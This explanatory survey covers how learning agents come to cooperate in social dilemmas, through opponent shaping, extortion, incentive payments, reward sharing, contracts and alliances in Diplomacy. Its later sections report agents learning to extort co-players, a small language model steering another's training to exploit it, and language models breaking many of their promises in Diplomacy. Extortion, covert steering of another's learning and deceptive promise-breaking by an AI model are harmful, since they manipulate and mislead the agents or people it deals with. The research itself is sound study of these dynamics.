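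| Agent | Reward with its own kind | Reward against a defector, compared with defecting | Co-player's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defects | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Switches when the co-player has gained too much | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Defects for good after any unexpected action | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only the third agent gave its co-player a reason to cooperate. The fourth behaved almost like a defector, even when paired with another agent of the same type. There is usually more than one way to cooperate, and it treated every unfamiliar action as defection. Measuring the co-player's gain avoids this mistake. The results in Pong were similar.

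The researchers also trained a new selfish agent against each frozen policy in Coins. It learned to cooperate with the switching agent but learned to grab every coin against a pure cooperator or a pure defector. They could not repeat this test in Pong because training was unstable.

The method depends on the designer's definition of cooperation, which here is the highest total reward. This definition suits symmetric games, but if there are several ways to divide the gains, two agents prepared for different divisions could each treat the other's fair play as defection. The agent also needs a simulator while it plays and knowledge of its co-player's reward function.

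### Detecting how cooperative a co-player is

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, replaced the switch with a sliding scale. They also trained a cooperative and a defecting policy, but then blended them:

probability of an action = w × its probability under the cooperative policy + (1 − w) × its probability under the defecting policy

If the cooperative policy fires the beam in Gathering 2 per cent of the time and the defecting policy 30 per cent, a blend with w = 0.5 fires it 16 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call w the cooperation degree. A policy with w = 0.6 is more cooperative than one with w = 0.3, but not necessarily twice as cooperative.

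To estimate how cooperative a co-player is, they trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, only on recordings of fully cooperative and fully defecting play. Yet its output for blends of the two rose almost linearly with their true degree of cooperation. This held in Gathering and Apple-Pear, a game where each agent prefers one of two fruits and cooperates by leaving the other alone.

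The agent then moves its own cooperation degree towards its estimate of the co-player's:

new degree = (1 − α) × old degree + α × detected degree

It also adds a small bonus, so it is always slightly more cooperative than its co-player appears to be. Without the bonus, two agents that both started by defecting would keep copying each other's defection. With a bonus of 0.05, α = 1 and perfect detection, they could go from 0 to full cooperation in about 20 adjustments. Against a committed defector, the agent's degree of cooperation would be only 0.05. In self-play, Wang and colleagues' agents reached full cooperation from every combination of cooperative and defecting starts.

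Unlike most of the experiments so far, this one included co-players that changed their behaviour without warning. In Apple-Pear, the co-player alternated between full cooperation and full defection, switching every 50 to 200 episodes. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the two players' total reward was higher than if the agent had always defected. Neither comparison is very demanding. The co-player's switches didn't depend on what the agent did, so always defecting would probably have earned the agent the most.

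Detection became less accurate when the co-player switched quickly. The agent needed several episodes to recognise a change, and by the time it had adjusted, the co-player might have changed again. The smoothing adds to the delay. In Gathering, α was 0.02, so even with a perfect detector the agent would need 34 updates to move halfway to its co-player's new degree and 114 to move 90 per cent of the way. A higher α would shorten the delay but make the agent overreact to a single misreading.

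### Anticipating what a co-player will learn

A co-player that is still learning will also change in response to how the agent treats it. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its behaviour partly to influence what the co-player learns. The "opponent" can equally be a partner. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first such method for reinforcement learning, LOLA.

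Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. The gradient ∇₁V₁ shows how agent 1's return changes with each of its own parameters. A "naive" learner follows this gradient and treats its co-player as fixed:

change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁

Here δ is the step size. A LOLA agent instead tries to maximise its return after its co-player has taken one naive step of its own, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂. For a small step, that return is approximately:

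V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁

The co-player's step depends on θ₁, because what it learns depends on how agent 1 behaves. Differentiating through that step adds a second term to the update:

change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The factor ∇₂V₁ shows which changes in the co-player would benefit agent 1, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ shows how agent 1 can influence the direction of the co-player's learning.

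A simplified repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows the difference. Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability y in each round. The agent answers cooperation with cooperation with probability x, and always answers defection with defection. Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 2 and raises the other's by 4, so over a long game the average rewards per round are:

V₁ = 4y − 2xy

V₂ = 4xy − 2y

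Suppose x, the agent's level of reciprocation, and y, the co-player's level of cooperation, are both 1/2. The agent's own gradient is −2y = −1, so a naive learner reciprocates less. Once x falls below 1/2, the co-player's gradient, 4x − 2, is negative, so the co-player learns to defect. LOLA adds the term η × (4 − 2x) × 4, which is 6 when η = 0.5. The total gradient is then +5, so the agent reciprocates more and the co-player learns to cooperate.

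This calculation assumes that the co-player is a naive learner and that the agent knows the co-player's rewards, step size and parameters. Foerster and colleagues also tried a version in which the agent estimates the parameters from the co-player's actions.

"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) reports 50 runs of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each agent gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 with exact gradients and −1.17 with gradients estimated from play, and most of them learned something close to tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54, both better than the average for two naive learners.

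In a version of Coins, about 80 per cent of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. When LOLA agents had to estimate each other's parameters, the figure fell to about 60 per cent.

Foerster and colleagues tested whether an agent that expects its co-player to use LOLA could exploit that co-player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this agent averaged −1.17 against a LOLA agent, worse than the −1.04 that a second LOLA agent averaged. They warned, however, that an adversary not limited to gradient-based search might still exploit LOLA.

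### From LOLA to advantage alignment

Two LOLA agents each wrongly assume that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) likewise attributes LOLA's failures to agents that act on the assumption that their co-player will give way. Its remedy restores a term that Foerster and colleagues left out of the derivative. In the example above, that term represents the extra payoff an agent loses by reciprocating when its co-player cooperates more often.

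COLA is a method for finding update rules that remain consistent when both agents are shaping each other's learning. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) addresses another weakness of LOLA, which is that it may differently update two networks that have different parameters but represent the same policy.

For large networks, the main obstacle is computation. Piche and colleagues note that LOLA's workload grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. *LOQA* (2024) assumes that the co-player favours actions with high Q-values and calculates how the agent's own behaviour changes those values, so it doesn't need to predict the co-player's next update.

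Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced this idea to a small change in ordinary reinforcement learning. Many algorithms make an action more or less likely according to its advantage, which is how much better the return is after that action than the average from the same state. Advantage alignment replaces the agent's advantage, A₁, with:

A₁ + βγ × (discounted sum of the agent's past advantages) × A₂

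A₂ is the co-player's advantage at the same step, and β sets the strength of the shaping. Training favours actions that benefit the co-player if things have gone well for the agent so far, and actions that harm the co-player if they have gone badly.

Suppose a defection has an advantage of 1 for the agent and −2 for the co-player, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If the agent's past advantages add up to 3, the adjusted advantage is 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × (−2) = −1.7, and training makes the defection less likely. If they add up to −3, the adjusted advantage is 3.7, and training makes the agent more likely to defect in retaliation.

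Duque and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, LOLA's update has a similar form. They also proved that the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't move agents away from one they have reached. But permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so the term doesn't help agents leave it. Still, in their experiments, agents trained from scratch on the repeated game learned a policy close to tit-for-tat.

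They also tested the method on Commons Harvest, where five copies of the trained agent shared the apple patches with two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a well-trained exploiter scores 1, their best agent averaged 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best alternative. They chose that agent from ten training runs, so a typical run may have done worse. With several co-players, the formula adds a separate term for each, as in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026).

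Piche and colleagues adapted advantage alignment for language models. In Trust-and-Split, the bargaining game with messages, the resulting agents averaged 41.6 per round with each other, which is closer to what pairs of unconditional cooperators got than to what pairs of defectors got. Against defectors they averaged 26.2, only slightly less than defectors got against each other. In one recorded game, an agent answered a greedy request with a greedy request of its own, then went back to sharing once its partner did.

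A newcomer trained for its own reward against a frozen alignment agent learned to cooperate with it, but one trained against GPT-OSS-120B did not. Without the alignment term, the agents became greedy in every run.

Two of eight training runs became greedy even with the alignment term. On a different model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. Training requires every agent's advantages, though the trained agent doesn't need them.

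### Extortion and how it can lead to cooperation

LOLA usually looks only one learning step ahead. Later methods, such as Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) from 2022, let the shaping agent play many episodes while a naive co-player updates its policy between them. The shaping agent tries to maximise its total reward over the whole sequence, so it can accept lower reward early on if that teaches the co-player to behave in a way that earns the shaping agent more later.

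An agent trained this way against naive learners tends to learn extortion. An extortionate strategy makes cooperation the co-player's best reply but keeps most of the gains. Press and Dyson showed in 2012 that such strategies exist for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs from earlier, this is one:

| Previous round | Agent's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
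| Only the agent cooperated | 30% |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% |

Over a long game, an agent that follows this table gets three times as much as its co-player, whatever the co-player does. If the co-player always defects, both get 0 per round. If it always cooperates, it gets 0.86 and the agent gets 2.57. The co-player therefore does best by cooperating, even though it would get 2 if the agent always cooperated too.

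The strategy works badly against itself. Each agent would have to get three times as much as the other, which is possible only if both get 0. Either agent could then do better by cooperating more.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explained why shaping can produce cooperation. They first trained shaping agents against naive learners on the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agents learned extortion even if they started out always defecting. When two of these extortionate agents trained against each other, both became cooperative. A mixed population of shaping agents and naive learners also reached cooperation. A population of shaping agents alone stayed in mutual defection because, without naive learners, no agent could observe that its behaviour affected what others learned.

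The same account explains why LOLA works when it looks a few steps ahead but fails when it looks many steps ahead. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts from its co-player's current policy. After a few simulated steps, this learner still resembles the real co-player, which is also trying to shape the other agent's learning. After many steps, the simulated learner has become easy to extort, so both LOLA agents learn extortion and earn little reward when they play each other. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this by training a new naive learner against a LOLA policy that had looked 20 steps ahead, and found that the policy extorted the learner.

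They also found that whether shaping agents cooperated with each other depended on the training rule. A naive learner usually averages over a batch of parallel games, so any single action has only a small effect on its next update. The M-FOS rule gives too much weight to the current episode and so obscures the action's effect on later episodes. With the same network and the same mixed population, shaping agents trained by a rule that corrected this imbalance cooperated with each other, while those trained by the M-FOS rule ended up defecting.

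The researchers also used CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup in which agents can temporarily freeze each other with a beam. Their agents influenced naive learners to fire less and do more than their share of the cleaning. The naive learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods. Two shaping agents fired less at each other and divided the cleaning more evenly.

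### Steering a language model

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model could steer another's learning through play alone. Both agents used gemma-2-2b-it, a small model. The naive learner updated its weights after each 20-round episode. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated its weights only after five episodes. The table shows average rewards per round after training:

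| Game | Two naive learners, each | Shaper | Its co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept its co-player cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. The co-player could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by always defecting, but the behavior it learned earned a tenth of that. An otherwise naive learner given similar information about past rounds did not achieve the same effect, so the shaper's extra information alone does not explain its advantage.

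Shaping helped both agents in the Stag Hunt, where the shaper also gains if its co-player learns to hunt the stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper led its co-player to mutual cooperation only when the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. A shaper therefore steers its co-player toward whatever outcome benefits the shaper. These experiments used one small model and games with two actions, so they don't show whether larger models, or models that can talk to each other, are as easy to steer.

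### Cooperation from a varied pool of co-players

Weis and colleagues argue that agents can learn to cooperate without modeling how their co-player learns and without being divided into shapers and naive learners. Their agents are ordinary selfish learners with a network that retains information from the whole episode. They play half of their 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against another learning agent and half against a random fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy is a set of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

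Defection is the best reply to most of the random strategies in the pool. In this version of the game, cooperating reduces an agent's reward by 1 and gives its co-player 2. If a strategy reacted only to the agent's last move, cooperating would be worthwhile only when it made the strategy more than 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate next time, which would be true of one random strategy in eight. An agent therefore has a reason to test its co-player before settling on cooperation or defection.

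Weis and colleagues tried both A2C, a standard actor-critic method, and predictive policy improvement, which trains a network to predict how a game will continue. In the second method, the agent uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours the moves that lead to higher rewards. Agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other.

Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection instead:

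- **The agent knows whom it is facing.** At the start of each episode, the agent received either the fixed strategy's five probabilities or a signal that its co-player was another learner.
- **There are no fixed strategies.** The agent trained only against another learning agent.

The second change removes the need to learn how to adapt. The first probably has a similar effect, because an agent that recognises other learners from the start can always defect against them while still choosing the best reply to each fixed strategy.

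The researchers then tested the proposed path to cooperation one step at a time, using agents trained by predictive policy improvement:

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed strategies, which taught it to find the best reply within an episode.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The newcomer learned extortion. It behaved in a way that made cooperation the frozen agent's best reply, and took the larger share of the reward.
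3. They trained two of these extortionate agents against each other. Within each episode, each agent's pressure led the other to cooperate more. Updates to the weights then reinforced this, and both policies became cooperative.

All of this happens at once in the mixed pool, where the fixed strategies require an agent to keep adapting, which leaves it open to pressure from other learners. Partway through this training, agents tried to extort each other at the start of an episode and cooperated more later in it. Each agent learns quickly within an episode and slowly across training, so the researchers don't have to assign fast and slow learning to different agents.

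### The risk of being adaptable

The third step was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of extortionate A2C agents first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. In the second step, the A2C newcomer got about 1.25 per round from the frozen agent, more than the 1 that mutual cooperation gives, and its irregular play looked more like a search for specific weaknesses than simple extortion. A2C and the other method both led to cooperation in the full mixed pool, but the evidence for why comes mainly from the other method.

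All of the evidence also comes from a single game with two players, two actions and small networks. Weis and colleagues expect the result to extend to large models, because these already adapt to what they read and train on very varied data. Piche and colleagues' experiments suggest that adaptability alone is not enough, since every language model they trained by ordinary self-play became greedy. This fits the finding that agents defect without a varied pool of co-players. Adding past versions of the agent as opponents did not prevent greed either, so the pool may need co-players that behave in ways the agent would not produce itself. Baker's agents learned reciprocity from a different source of variety, randomised preferences.

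A more basic concern is that cooperation in this account depends on agents being exploitable. Weis and colleagues answer that the pressure is mutual, because an agent that tries to extort another learner can be extorted itself. That pressure protects an agent only if its co-player also adapts. The extortionate strategy in the table above never changes, so an agent that looks for the best reply within an episode should cooperate with it and accept 0.86 per round while the other side gets 2.57. Refusing would leave both with 0, so refusing makes sense only if it might change the other agent's behaviour later.

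If an agent keeps updating its weights after training, a hostile co-player can also teach it, over many episodes, to accept less than it could have guaranteed itself, as Garcia Segura and colleagues' naive learner shows. Freezing the weights prevents this, and Piche and colleagues' frozen alignment agents held up well against a newcomer trained to exploit them. But a frozen agent can still adapt within an episode, and a newcomer can use that to extort it, as in Weis and colleagues' second step.

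## Letting agents change the rewards or form alliances

Agents can also change their relationship themselves, by rewarding a co-player for cooperating or by giving it a share of their own rewards. The rewards then change during training, as they did for Baker's agents, but the agents make the changes, not the designer. In games with three or more players, agents can also form alliances without changing the rewards.

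### When a payment turns defection into cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from earlier, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 2 and raises its co-player's by 4. Suppose the agent promises to pay its co-player an amount x whenever the co-player cooperates. If x is above 2, the co-player does better by cooperating, whatever the agent does. If x is below 4, the agent still gains, because the co-player's cooperation is worth 4 to it. With a payment of 3, the payoffs are:

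| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | −1, 5 | −2, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the agent defects and the co-player cooperates. Both get 1 instead of the 0 they would get from mutual defection. But the payment gives the agent no reason to cooperate, so the pair's total is 2 when it could have been 4.

If both promise to pay 3, cooperation becomes the better choice for both. The payments cancel out and each gets 2. An agent that withdrew its promise would get only 1, because it would still cooperate to earn its co-player's payment, while its co-player would go back to defecting.

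These calculations assume that promises are binding. Otherwise, once the co-player has cooperated, the agent would be better off keeping the 3. Most of the methods below avoid this problem because the training program makes every payment automatically.

### Learning what to pay

The simplest way to let agents reward each other is gifting, an extra action that sends reward to a co-player. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two versions. In zero-sum gifting, the giver loses as much reward as the recipient gains. In the other version, each agent has a gift budget for the episode, and gifts reduce that budget instead of the giver's reward. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses zero-sum gifts to make agents more likely to reach a better equilibrium in games that have several.

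Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to learning when to give, because it maximises the return within each episode. A gift lowers the giver's reward immediately but can benefit the giver only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, separated paying from acting. Their method, LIO, gives each agent a second neural network, the incentive function. It takes in the agent's observation and its co-players' actions, and outputs a payment for each co-player, up to a fixed maximum. Training repeats four steps:

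1. The agents play an episode, and each agent's training reward includes the payments it receives.
2. Each agent updates its policy.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function according to how its payments, by changing what its co-players learned, affected its own reward from the game.

This is a form of opponent shaping, like LOLA, but the agent influences its co-players through payments instead of its moves. The agent also measures the effect after the co-players have updated their policies, while LOLA predicts the update.

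In a two-player version of Escape Room, an agent gets a reward of −1 for pulling the lever, and the other gets 10 for leaving. LIO agents came close to the highest possible total of 9, while ordinary learners ended up with a negative total. Learners with a gift action solved the game in only some of the 20 runs.

LIO agents also divided the work in Cleanup. One cleaned the river while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Partway through training, the apple collector gave much larger rewards for removing waste than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Later it rewarded misses too, probably because the cleaner rarely missed by then.

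Agents lose very little by rewarding each other. The recipient's training reward includes the full amount, but the giver's policy is trained without any deduction. The deduction applies only when training the incentive function, where Yang and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.0001 in Cleanup, so giving a reward of 2 counted as a loss of 0.0002. They found that too high a weight drove these rewards to zero before the agents could learn what giving them achieved.

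In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the weight on the cost of payments was zero. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in this game, but the proof also leaves out this cost. In their version, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so a payer that bore the full cost would gain only from payments between 1 and 2. Their agents could pay up to 3. The experiments therefore show that agents can learn which payments change a co-player's behaviour, but not that the payments would be worth making if the payer bore their full cost.

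When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner that couldn't give rewards, the LIO agent defected and the learner cooperated, as in the table above.

### Giving away a share

An agent can also give away a share of its rewards. Scaling all the rewards up or down scales the gifts too, so a share large enough to make cooperation worthwhile remains large enough.

In *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2021) let agents choose these shares at every step. Each agent has one policy for dividing its reward between itself and its neighbours and another for acting in the game. The shares add up to 1, so sharing doesn't change the total reward. Training optimises the acting policy for the agent's own reward after sharing, but the sharing policy for the total reward of all agents. An agent may therefore give away reward even if it ends up with less. This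 suits agents with a common goal, such as one city's traffic lights, better than competitors, such as rival companies' vehicles.

The researchers first tested the method on a small dilemma in a corridor, where two agents can race for a nearby goal in the middle or walk to separate goals at the ends. If both race, only one gets the reward. One agent learned to give its whole reward to the other, so it gained nothing by winning the race, and the two went to separate goals.

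In a larger test, called Jungle, 20 agents earn 1 for eating and 2 for attacking another agent, which costs the victim 4. In two traffic tests, each agent controls the lights at one junction, and a lower score is better:

| Method | Jungle: reward per step | Traffic, 36 junctions: red lights per vehicle at each | Traffic, 33 junctions in Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.66 | 0.78 | 2.02 |
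| Fixed shares | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.94 |
| Learned shares | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| LIO | 0.00 | 7.74 | 19.15 |
| Estimated limit | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Fixed shares hardly improved on no sharing, so most of the gain came from adjusting the shares. In the traffic test with 36 junctions, most agents kept less of their own reward during the two rush hours, when one junction's queue was more likely to affect the next. LIO's poor results are weaker evidence about payments in general, because each LIO agent sets its payments to raise its own reward, while Yi and colleagues' sharing policies train directly for the group's total, which is what the tests measure. Yi and colleagues add that LIO has settings that are hard to tune.

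In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), agents also divide up their own rewards. The share an agent gives each co-player depends on an estimate of their social relationship.

In *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, Radke and Tilbury (2023) let agents adjust their own credos, the weights on self, team and everyone that Radke had previously kept fixed. After every 96 episodes of Cleanup, each agent could move 0.2 of its weight from one group to another. The six agents started with full sharing, which was known to work poorly, and ended with an average reward of 320, compared with 264 for agents that kept full sharing throughout. Agents with fixed credos that shared only within their teams did better still. In the one run described in detail, an agent switched from cleaning to picking apples, which left four pickers and two cleaners.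 There were only four runs of each kind.

Here each agent adjusts its credo to raise its own reward after sharing, which could undermine the arrangement. Each agent puts part of its reward into a common pool and gets back a share proportional to the weight it places on everyone. Suppose four pickers earn 450 each, two cleaners earn nothing, and all six share fully, so that each gets 300. A picker that moves 0.2 of its weight to itself keeps 90 and gets about 236 from the pool, for a total of 326. A cleaner that makes the same change drops to 248. Pickers therefore have a reason to become more selfish, and if they all do, the cleaners lose their reason to clean. In the run described, a picker put slightly more weight on itself than its cleaning teammate did, but the experiment was too short to tell whether this would continue.

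The methods differ in who bears the cost and what the agents are trying to achieve:

| Method | What each agent learns | Who pays | Is total reward conserved? | What the learning aims to raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues: learned shares | How much of its reward each neighbour gets | The giver | Yes | The group's total |
| Yang and colleagues: LIO | How much to pay for each action | Almost nobody | No | The payer's own reward from the game |
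| Zero-sum gifting | When to give | The giver | Yes | The giver's own reward |
| Gifting from a budget | When to give | The designer, who sets the budget | No | The giver's own reward |
| Radke and Tilbury: self-tuning credo | Its weights on self, team and everyone | Agents that put in more than they get back | Yes | The agent's own reward after sharing |

### Payments that keep up with changing rewards

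A fixed payment works only while the game's rewards stay roughly the same size, even though scaling every reward equally doesn't change the agents' relationship. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a payment of 3 is enough to make the co-player cooperate. If every payoff becomes ten times as large, cooperating costs the co-player 20, and a payment of 3 is too small to change its choice. If every payoff shrinks to a tenth, the co-player's cooperation is worth only 0.4 to the payer, far less than the 3 it pays.

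Rewards can change when a sensor wears out, demand rises or a system moves from simulation to the real world. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) shows how such changes affect MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value. Under MATE, cooperation is the better choice only if a token is worth at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. With the payoffs used here, these are 2 and 2/3, so a token must be worth at least 2. If the payoffs increase tenfold, it must be worth at least 20.

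Their own method, DRIVE, has no fixed amount to set. It calculates each transfer from the agents' current rewards:

1. Each agent checks whether its latest reward, together with its prospects, is at least as good as it expected. If so, it reports the reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own average reward so far in that stage of training, and sends back the difference.
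3. The reporting agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its training reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own.

Suppose one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator. The defector gets 4 and reports it. The cooperator's average is −2, so it sends back −2 − 4 = −6. The defector's training reward falls to −2 and the cooperator's rises to 4. The exchange has swapped the temptation and the sucker's payoff:

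| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 4, −2 |
| **Agent defects** | −2, 4 | 0, 0 |

Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the co-player does. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten changes the difference to −60, and the swap still works.

The full swap happens only once the cooperator's average has fallen to −2, as it does when the exploitation continues. After a single defection in a long period of cooperation, the average is still close to 2, so the defector's training reward is just under 2, almost the same as if it had cooperated. Altmann and colleagues use the average so that one lucky or unlucky step doesn't trigger a large transfer. The drawback is that the method barely discourages occasional defection.

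The researchers tested DRIVE in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in a version of Harvest with twelve. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in Coins and Harvest. The researchers then varied the rewards during training, using a multiplier that changed in one of four ways: it rose steadily from 1 to 5, shrank to less than 2 per cent of its starting value, rose in steps from 10, or swung up and down while fading.

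The first three changes had little effect on DRIVE. Under the fourth, cooperation dipped whenever the multiplier was close to zero, which made all outcomes worth nearly the same, and then recovered. MATE stayed cooperative only in Harvest under the steady rise, and it sometimes did worse than learners without payments. LIO stayed cooperative under every change in four-player Coins but became less cooperative in the other games.

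The comparison put MATE at a disadvantage. Its token was worth 1, the minimum for the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in these tests, so any increase in the payoffs would make the token too small. A token worth 5 would have been large enough throughout the steady rise. But to choose such a token, a designer must know in advance how far the rewards will grow, which DRIVE doesn't require.

Altmann and colleagues' proofs for DRIVE cover only changes that multiply or shift every agent's rewards by the same amount. If one agent's sensor fails and its rewards double, the exchange will treat it as an exploiter. The method also depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly. A defector that doesn't report its reward of 4 keeps all of it, and the cooperator is left with −2.

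The exchange preserves the total reward with two agents but not with three. If one agent exploits two neighbours that both average −2, it loses 6 while each of them gains 6, so the training rewards add up to 6 more than the agents earned.

### Two against one

In a zero-sum game with three players, the rewards don't determine which two will side against the third, so that depends on how the players behave. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, found that forming an alliance is often itself a social dilemma.

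They generated 1,000 random games in which three players choose between two actions and divide a prize of 1. In each game, they fixed one player's policy and checked whether the other two then faced a social dilemma, which they call an alliance dilemma. They found one in 54 per cent of the games for at least one of the 11 fixed policies they tried. The definition of a social dilemma given earlier also requires mutual cooperation to beat taking turns at exploiting each other, but this count does not. Only 12 per cent of the games with an alliance dilemma met that condition.

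Two of these games are simple enough to play with coins. In Matching, a player whose coin differs from the other two gets nothing, and the other two split the prize. In Odd One Out, the player whose coin differs takes the whole prize. If all three coins match, each player gets a third in both games. Suppose the third player always shows heads:

| Learner 1, learner 2 | Rewards in Matching | Rewards in Odd One Out |
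|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3 |
| Heads, tails | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Tails, heads | 0, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| Tails, tails | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |

In Matching, the two learners would do best if both showed tails, which would give them 1/2 each and the third player nothing. But a learner that shows tails gets nothing if the other shows heads. Heads is never worse than tails and is better whenever the other learner might show heads. Hughes and colleagues' learners ended up showing heads and getting 1/3 each, unless they started out playing as allies.

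Greed causes the problem in Odd One Out. Each learner can win the whole prize by showing tails while the other shows heads, so both learned to show tails and got nothing. If both used the same policy without coordinating, they would do best by showing heads three quarters of the time, and each would get an average of 3/8 of the prize. Allies that could agree to take turns showing tails would average 1/2 each.

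### Contracts between agents

Hughes and colleagues then built a longer game, also called Gifting, in which players give each other chips instead of rewards. Each of the three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must give one of these chips to another player or throw one away. The players with the most chips at the end share a prize of 1.

Giving a chip away only helps a rival, so it is an equilibrium for all three players to always discard, which gives each of them 1/3. Two players that exchanged chips would get 1/2 each, but the first to give risks getting nothing back. Ordinary learners soon discarded everything. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that copied another player's moves, the copied player learned to give it chips. The learners therefore did not become reliable partners on their own, although they could respond to one.

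Hughes and colleagues let agents sign contracts. At every step, each agent can propose a contract that names a partner, an action for itself and an action for the partner. If two agents propose the same contract, the game blocks all their other actions, so they have to carry it out. The agents learn which contracts to propose from the same rewards that train their moves.

Two agents that could sign contracts consistently split the prize and left a third agent, which couldn't, with nothing. When all three could sign, they competed to be one of the two partners, and agents that signed more contracts collected more chips.

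Hughes and colleagues also tried contracts that agents could break. An agent had six steps to carry out its promise, and the penalty for breaking it was 1, equal to the whole prize. Agents in this situation learn never to sign, because early in training they move almost at random and break most of their promises by accident. The researchers solved this by making agents propose matching contracts at least some of the time during training. The agents first signed contracts to discard chips and later discovered contracts to exchange them. They gave fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because they did not always keep their promises.

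The rewards for winning stayed the same in all these experiments. The contracts changed how the agents treated each other by making it safe to give first.

### Diplomacy: alliances that shift within a game

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War. Before each turn, the players negotiate, often in private, and then secretly write orders that all take effect at once. An army can support another player's attack, but promises of support are not binding. The game is zero-sum, yet players need allies to carry out their plans (*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, 2025).

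In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, which played the full game of Diplomacy at a human level, and Diplodocus, which played a version without negotiation. Players of that version can still communicate through their moves. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a professional player recalls a game as Austria in which Diplodocus, playing Italy, entered an Austrian home territory early. Players often treat this as an act of war, but Diplodocus finished the game in a very strong position.

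Cicero combined a language model with a planning system and learned from records of human games. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, instead tested general-purpose language models that had no special training for the game. They used another model to identify the promises that each player made and to judge whether its next orders kept them. The table shows the percentage of promises that four models broke, in eight games each:

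| Promise | Qwen3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi K2 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to interfere | 25.3 | 10.4 | 29.9 | 23.2 |
| Not to attack | 34.1 | 18.9 | 49.3 | 28.7 |
| To attack together | 62.3 | 59.8 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| To support a unit | 74.4 | 65.8 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

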